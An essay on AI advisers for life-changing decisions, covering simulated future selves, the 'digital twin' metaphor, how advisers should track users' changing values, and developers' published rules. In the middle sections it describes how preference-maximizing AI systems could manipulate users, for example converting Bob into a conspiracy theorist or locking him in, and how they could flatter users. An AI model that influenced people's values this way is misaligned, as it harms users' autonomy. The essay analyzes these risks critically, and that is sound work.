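Every simulated self described a life that had turned out well. The researchers wanted to present the best realistic version of each path without implying that one was better. According to Science News, imagining negative futures can also increase distress, which is a reasonable concern in an experiment with young adults who are worried about their future.

But this means the older selves were always going to approve of the choice. Harman's objections to relying on later gladness apply more strongly here, because nobody had actually become glad. Howard would have a helper consider every possible future, but a participant who met only one self heard from only one. Meeting two selves partly corrects this, but it still leaves out a doctor who burned out or an engineer who wished she had studied medicine.

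The experiment can't show whether any of the simulations were accurate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the older selves as "simulations, not prophecies". They measured what participants preferred a few minutes after the conversation but didn't check whether anyone later acted on it. Nobody can yet compare the participants with themselves at 50.

A more basic problem for transformative choices is that the system built each older self largely from what the young person hoped for at the time. If Adam used it at 35, he would meet a father who had achieved what Adam wants at 35, not one whose values had changed in ways Adam hadn't expected. A conversation like this may help people think about what they want now, but they would learn little from it about what they will want later.

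Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a careers app could show users vivid future selves only in jobs its business partners wanted to fill. Users might not notice the pressure, since it would come in their own voice. They recommend that apps show several futures by default, say clearly that these are hypothetical, and let users correct details that seem wrong. Siavash could also ask to meet a version of himself who left teaching after two years. He should treat that story as invention too, but it might remind him to ask real former teachers why they left.

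### Why "digital twin" is a misleading name

Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their simulations digital twins. In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual model that uses a stream of data to stay up to date with a physical object, such as a turbine. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, point out that by this definition even a very detailed model isn't a digital twin if it never changes with the object. They think the name gives personalized AI undeserved scientific credibility.

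They consider three things that calling a system someone's twin might mean:

- **It produces what the person would say.** Researchers trained a model on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and put the same ten questions to both. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could generally tell the real answers from the model's.
- **It has the knowledge behind the person's life and acts consistently across all parts of it.** A model trained only on Parfit's philosophy would know nothing of his passion for photography. It might guess that he liked taking photos because many similar people do, but that would be the right answer for the wrong reason.
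- **It has experiences like the person's.** Annoni and colleagues think current language models almost certainly aren't conscious.

They conclude that current systems fail on all three counts. The evidence on the first is the most likely to go out of date, since the Dennett study appeared in 2024 and newer models imitate people better. They also raise a problem that better imitation wouldn't solve. A trained model stays fixed while the person changes, so it isn't clear which version of the person it should match. A model trained on Adam's messages at 35 would still sound like the director of a theater company after he had become a father and lost interest in the theater.

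The name fits a future self even less well. An engineer can correct a model of a turbine by comparing it with the real one. Adam at 65 doesn't exist yet, so there are no data to correct a model of him. If Adam stays childless, there will never be any data on the father he might have been.

Annoni and colleagues worry most about people who are grieving, seriously ill or looking for psychological support, because they may trust such a system too much or become attached to it. Someone facing a transformative choice could do the same. If Adam thinks he has met his twin, he may feel he is ignoring himself when he disagrees with it.

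Register and colleagues use the plainer term "AI SIM", short for an AI simulation of an individual mind. *From AI SIM to AI twinning* (2026) places these systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. The older selves in the experiment belong near the imitation end. Charlie could describe them to Adam as stories about how his life might go.

### Using AI without a forecast

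A chatbot can help Siavash without predicting who he will become. It can find out what a new teacher earns, list training routes he hasn't heard of and help him prepare questions for Nasrin. Villiger also thinks that AI can help people who have to commit to one of two options that are on a par, in Chang's sense. The conversation may prompt them to think of a reason of their own, or they may adopt one from the chatbot's text. He warns against asking a chatbot what to do and committing to whatever it recommends, because people would then have made no reason their own.

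Chang is developing a chatbot of this kind. According to Science News, her exercises take hours. Users consider whether the choice is really hard and how each option might turn out well or badly, and then whether they can commit to either. Some may find that they aren't ready, and Chang thinks it may then be rational to wait.

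## Which values an AI adviser should follow as its user changes

A chatbot can tell Siavash what teachers earn without knowing what he cares about, but an adviser that he consults every week for years needs a record of his values, and that record will go out of date. Suppose he set up the adviser three years ago, when he was happy in the city, and told it that he wanted to be a managing director by 40. After a few terms of trial lessons, he writes that he no longer cares about promotion. The adviser could treat this as a temporary doubt and keep pushing him toward that goal, or it could drop the goal as soon as he does.

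An AI adviser can preserve the values its user started with, or it can adjust to whatever the user values or aspires to at the moment. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the first policy "dropping anchor" and the second "chasing the horizon", and calls the difficulty of choosing between them the Anchoring Problem. The problem arises only for personalized advisers, which are meant to guide each user by that user's own values. A generic adviser, such as a chatbot built to answer as a Catholic, keeps the same creed however its user changes. Lang prefers personalized advisers partly because, when a user begins to doubt a generic adviser's creed, that adviser can only argue back.

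### What goes wrong when a system maximizes preferences

Developers train AI systems to score well on some measure, and a system may find ways of scoring well that nobody intended. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what this means when people's preferences can change. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step, in which a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The aim is to maximize the expected total reward.

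Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same step differently before and after a change. The system's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world, so developers must decide which θ to use when scoring each step.

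In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. He scores each exposure at -100 now and would score each at 100 after converting. The table applies these scores to three exposures in a row.

| Whose preferences do the scoring | First exposure | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob before any exposure | -100 | -100 | -100 | -300 |
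| Current: Bob as he is at each step | -100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Final: Bob as he ends up | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

A system that scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step will convert him if it has at least three steps, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. If the system instead scores every step by his final preferences, it can raise its score by manipulating him even if there is only one step, because it also uses his converted preferences to score the exposure that converted him.

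Following Bob's initial preferences looks safe in the table only because the system met him before he changed. If it had met him afterwards, its best policy would be to keep him a conspiracy theorist and convert him again if he ever lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every year wouldn't necessarily help, since the converted Bob would say he was happy as he was.

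Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of the would-be poet. Derek wants above all to write poetry but never gets started, and an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he became a poet, though, he would dislike the life. An assistant that served his initial preferences would keep encouraging him, even though he would lose 10 points at each step by his new preferences.

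One of their theorems fits transformative choices. It concerns a person with two possible sets of preferences and a system that can trigger an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average rating in the long run would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximizes current preferences over a long enough period will bring the change about, however much the person dislikes the idea beforehand. If Adam would rate his life even slightly higher as a father, an adviser of this kind that could tip his decision would push him into fatherhood. The calculation also assumes that the two Adams' ratings are on one scale, which Pettigrew found hard to establish.

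Making the system plan over a shorter period removes some of these incentives, because the system no longer gains from slow kinds of influence. But it can encourage others. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but loses trust later, and a short-sighted system doesn't take that later loss into account.

Carroll and colleagues think common training methods already resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximizing current preferences. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers. This is more like maximizing final preferences, because people judge an answer after it has affected them, and it may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

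The most cautious of the eight objectives they compare would let a system act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as the system doing nothing, under every set of preferences they might come to have. Reminding Siavash of an application deadline might pass this test. Persuading him to apply would fail if he might come to have even one set of preferences under which he would rather the system had stayed silent. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, which is the right result. But Siavash has asked for help, and he may change no matter what the adviser does.

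The numbers can't show which changes are acceptable, either, because Bob's figures could equally describe a student who hates classical music, is made to listen to it, and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between a system that rarely does anything and one that relies on a judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They find it somewhat reassuring that people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

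### Two models of one user

Lang proposes an adviser with two models of its user, one of who they are now and one of who they aspire to be. Both draw on questionnaires and interviews, and perhaps on data such as search history and purchases. Lang recommends combining these sources because people don't always know or tell the truth about themselves, while records of behavior leave a lot out and are open to interpretation.

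When the user asks for advice, the adviser compares the two models and gives the answer that seems most likely to narrow the gap between them. For example, if someone staying with a family abroad asks whether to eat the meat dish their host has cooked, the answer depends on whether they aspire to be a strict vegetarian or just to think more carefully about what they eat.

This design follows what people now hope to become, rather than the values they act on today or a forecast of their later ones. That suits Siavash once he has begun to aspire to teach, but it can't help Adam decide whether to aspire to fatherhood. The aspirational model may also be vague, romanticized or contradictory, as people's hopes often are, and Lang expects it to keep changing.

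### When Siavash disowns a goal

If a user rejects what the adviser takes to be one of their values, Lang sees three possible explanations. The table applies them to Siavash.

| Explanation | What he might say | Other signs | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | "I never wanted that" | The adviser had little information, or poor information | Correct its record |
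| His values have changed | "I no longer want that" | The old goal feels foreign to him | Revise its models |
| He is excusing a lapse | Either of these | He feels that he has let himself down | Help him with whatever he finds hard |

A lapse is the hardest to recognize because it can sound like a change of heart. Someone who finds it painful to give away money may decide that the principle behind giving was too demanding. They may have reconsidered what they owe others, or they may still hold the principle and want an excuse. Lang suggests that guilt and a sense of self-betrayal point to a lapse, while feeling estranged from the old value points to a real change.

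These signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he believes it is wrong. An adviser that went by his guilt would have urged him to turn Jim in. Siavash may likewise feel that he is letting down his team at the bank even though he has truly stopped wanting to run it.

Lang's remedy is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user work out together what has happened and each can ask the other for reasons. The adviser assumes that values persist unless something has changed them. It needs little explanation for a small change with an obvious cause, but much more for one that is abrupt, major and poorly explained. The adviser can't forbid the user to do anything; it can only decline to revise its models until it has heard enough, and it must explain honestly why it is doubtful.

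Suppose Siavash has a trial lesson on Thursday and an interview for promotion on Friday, and asks the adviser to plan his week. The adviser suggests canceling the lesson so he can prepare for the interview. He writes back that he doesn't want the promotion. The adviser replies that three years ago he described it as his main goal, and asks whether that was a mistake or something has changed. He says he wanted it then but doesn't now.

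The adviser asks whether he would take the job if the bank offered it to him tomorrow without an interview. If he immediately says yes, he probably still wants it and is dreading Friday's interview. The adviser can tell him so and offer to help him practice. But he might say he would turn it down because he would mind losing his Thursday lessons more than missing out on the money. That would fit what he has been saying about his pupils for months. The adviser should then stop treating promotion as part of who he wants to be, and plan the week around the lessons.

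### A change that the user can't explain

Co-reasoning works well here because Siavash changed slowly and talked about the change as it happened. Adam's case is harder. Last year he told his adviser that he would never let the theater company close. Three weeks after his daughter's birth, he writes that he wants to close it. When the adviser asks why, he says only that he looked at his daughter and the company stopped mattering.

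By Lang's standard, Adam should have to explain himself at length, because the change is sudden and large and he has given almost no reason for it. But people often can't give reasons for loving a newborn, and nothing he could say would justify closing the company to someone with the values he had last year. An adviser that insisted on such a justification would be most suspicious of the changes that make a choice transformative.

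Lang partly answers this by requiring users to justify the claim that their values have changed, not the new values themselves, so Adam doesn't have to prove that a child matters more than a theater. Lang also accepts a transformative experience, such as the one Adam has just had, as grounds for a radical revision. But a birth brings exhaustion as well as love, so Adam could have sent the same message even if he would miss the company terribly by spring.

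When the evidence doesn't settle the matter, Lang thinks the adviser should leave its models unchanged and wait for more. That is sensible for its records, but if the adviser keeps giving Adam advice in the meantime, it favors last year's hopes over any change he can't explain. It would do better to tell him that it can't yet say which values to go by, and look for a step he can reverse. For example, he could suspend performances for six months and ask a friend to look after the accounts.

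Co-reasoning also favors people who argue well. A lawyer might talk an adviser into accepting a lapse as a change of heart, while someone who has really changed but isn't good with words may fail to convince it. Lang recognizes that designers still need to work out how to help people who have little insight into themselves or can't manage a long discussion. An adviser could do better by giving more weight to what people do over several months. If Siavash keeps turning up on Thursdays even when it means giving something up, he shouldn't have to explain why eloquently.

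The burden also should not fall only on people who change. Siavash might keep saying out of habit that he wants promotion, long after he has stopped doing anything to get it. Lang wants the adviser to raise such discrepancies too, which would keep it from treating Siavash's oldest answers as the truest.

### When the adviser helps to cause the change

An adviser that talks with Siavash every week may influence his values. If it describes him as someone who needs to be useful, he may assume that it knows him better than he does, accept the description, and begin to live up to it. Lang calls this the interference problem. The risk is greatest for people who consult an adviser constantly, trust it too readily, or have few people to talk to. It also depends on whether the adviser sticks to facts or exploits its users' emotions and biases.

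Co-reasoning doesn't remove this risk, because the adviser may supply the reasons that it later accepts. Suppose it spends six months telling Siavash that work should leave something behind. If he then gives that as his reason for wanting to teach, his explanation will sound thoughtful and fit everything in the record. Something the adviser hadn't suggested, such as an afternoon with the boy who always adds the denominators, would be better evidence.

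An adviser that tries to narrow the gap between a user's present and aspirational selves poses a similar danger. It can do so by helping Siavash become a better teacher, or by persuading him to hope for less. If developers trained it to make the gap as small as possible, it might learn to do whichever was easier, much as Carroll and colleagues' systems make people easier to satisfy. Developers would therefore need to check that users weren't just giving up their ambitions.

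Lang proposes that advisers influence people as little as possible by default and let users choose a more forceful style. Lang also points out that friends, advertisers and politicians already shape what people want, usually with less consent. That is true, but an adviser has an extra difficulty because, unlike most advertisers, it claims to follow Siavash's values and uses its own record of them to judge whether it has helped him.

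Better alignment could strengthen this influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that people are more likely to trust a system that closely matches their values, and that this trust gives the system more power to shape those values. The paper also warns that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from transformative experiences. So developers can't avoid the problem by holding Siavash to what he wanted when he signed up.

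Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also assume that AI will influence people's preferences and that this isn't bad in itself. They think a system following the cautious standard that Carroll and colleagues propose would too often do nothing. Instead, they would let a system pursue a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit is that the person, judging by their new preferences, mustn't be too dissatisfied with what happened. As a contented conspiracy theorist, Bob would pass that test, so it isn't enough by itself. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, but the success of their proposal depends largely on whether those limits can be used to identify what was wrong with Bob's conversion without appealing to what he wanted before.

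Another of their limits is on conflict between layers of preference, from passing wants to goals, identity and abstract values. This could protect Siavash from an app that kept tempting him to spend money he was trying to save. But people changing vocation often feel torn for a while, and a strict limit on inner conflict might lead the adviser to steer him away from teaching just as he began to care about it.

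Kanwal and Tran usefully separate the system's actions from the setting its designers create. If the adviser's home screen shows Siavash a bar every morning with his progress toward managing director, it is already influencing him before he asks anything. The designers can remove the bar without solving the Anchoring Problem.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their AI models should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out Anthropic's rules for its model Claude. Under these rules, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and consider their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If someone plans to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs.

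Claude may influence people by legitimate means, such as evidence and good arguments, but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. It should usually volunteer information they would want. Under these rules, Claude could tell Siavash that the school won't pay for his training, even if he hadn't asked. It could also say that his savings looked thin, but it couldn't play on his fear of failure to keep him at the bank. These rules allow more unrequested advice than Akhlaghi would, though Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views.

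For Askell and Carlsmith, acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may be happy never to learn how to write it. This test works well when a person would reach the same answer before and after relying on Claude. It doesn't help Adam if both of his options are self-endorsing. Concern for his long-term flourishing doesn't settle the matter either, unless somebody says which values define flourishing.

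OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, have changed on persuasion. The first draft, described in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle because it might reinforce misinformation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts more emphasis on truthfulness, objectivity and avoiding flattery.

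In the 2026 account, users can override defaults such as objectivity only by saying so explicitly, so that the defaults don't "quietly drift based on vibes". This rule covers the model's behavior, but developers could apply the same idea to what an adviser records about its user. If Siavash had sounded tired for a month, the adviser would show him his recorded goal of promotion and ask whether he wanted to change it, rather than delete it on its own.

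OpenAI also says it intends its models to benefit users, not to maximize revenue or time spent on the site for its own sake. That should rule out keeping Siavash undecided so that he goes on chatting. It doesn't settle whether to judge his benefit by the standards he has now or by those he would have as a teacher.

The Model Spec ranks conflicting instructions by authority, with some of OpenAI's rules above anything that developers or users say. A change in a user's values produces a different kind of conflict. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Both instructions come from Alice, so ranking the user against the developer doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow. The assistant is in much the same position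 as the Russian nobleman's wife, and it has to find out whether Alice has changed her mind or is just hungry.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the rules intend. Some failures would also be hard to see in a single conversation. In the preliminary research, for example, one chatbot gave bolder career advice to people with higher incomes, and a chatbot could do that while still respecting each user's right to decide.

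### How an AI adviser differs from a friend

An adviser that keeps records can quote what Siavash wrote three years ago. Shireen remembers roughly what he wanted, and her memory has probably shifted as he has changed. An exact record can help him see that his values have changed, but it can also give too much authority to something he typed at midnight after a colleague's promotion. Friends forget a good deal, which makes it easier for people to change without accounting for everything they once said.

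The adviser also shares very little of his life. It has only what he tells it and perhaps what his devices record, so Lang thinks it must treat his account as evidence it can't replace. OpenAI likewise says its models rarely have full information about a user's situation. Shireen has seen him come home from lessons, and she may notice that he talks about his pupils at dinner and never mentions the bank. The adviser could ask him to describe such evenings, or suggest he ask her what she has noticed.

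Unlike the people around him, the AI adviser has nothing to gain or lose by his decision, though the company that runs it may. Shireen might see less of him if he moved to a school across town, and Nasrin needs a math teacher. But having no stake also means that the adviser doesn't share the consequences. If Charlie encourages Adam to have a child, he can expect Adam to call him for help in the middle of the night. That gives Charlie a reason to be careful and makes his encouragement worth more.

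The largest difference between an AI adviser and a friend like Shireen is scale. Askell and Carlsmith point out that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. If a million people asked an AI adviser whether to leave their jobs, and a slight bias in its answers changed one decision in a hundred, 10,000 people would choose differently. Shireen's bias affects Siavash and perhaps a few other friends, who also hear from people with different biases.

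Lang hopes that many personalized advisers, each following its own user, will reduce the danger of centralized influence. These advisers would certainly differ more than copies of one generic adviser, but if they all ran on the same underlying model, they could share a preference for, say, safe careers or dramatic fresh starts. No single user could see this preference, but the developer could look for it by comparing the advice given to thousands of people who described similar values. Developers who offer guidance on this scale have good reason to do so and to publish what they find.
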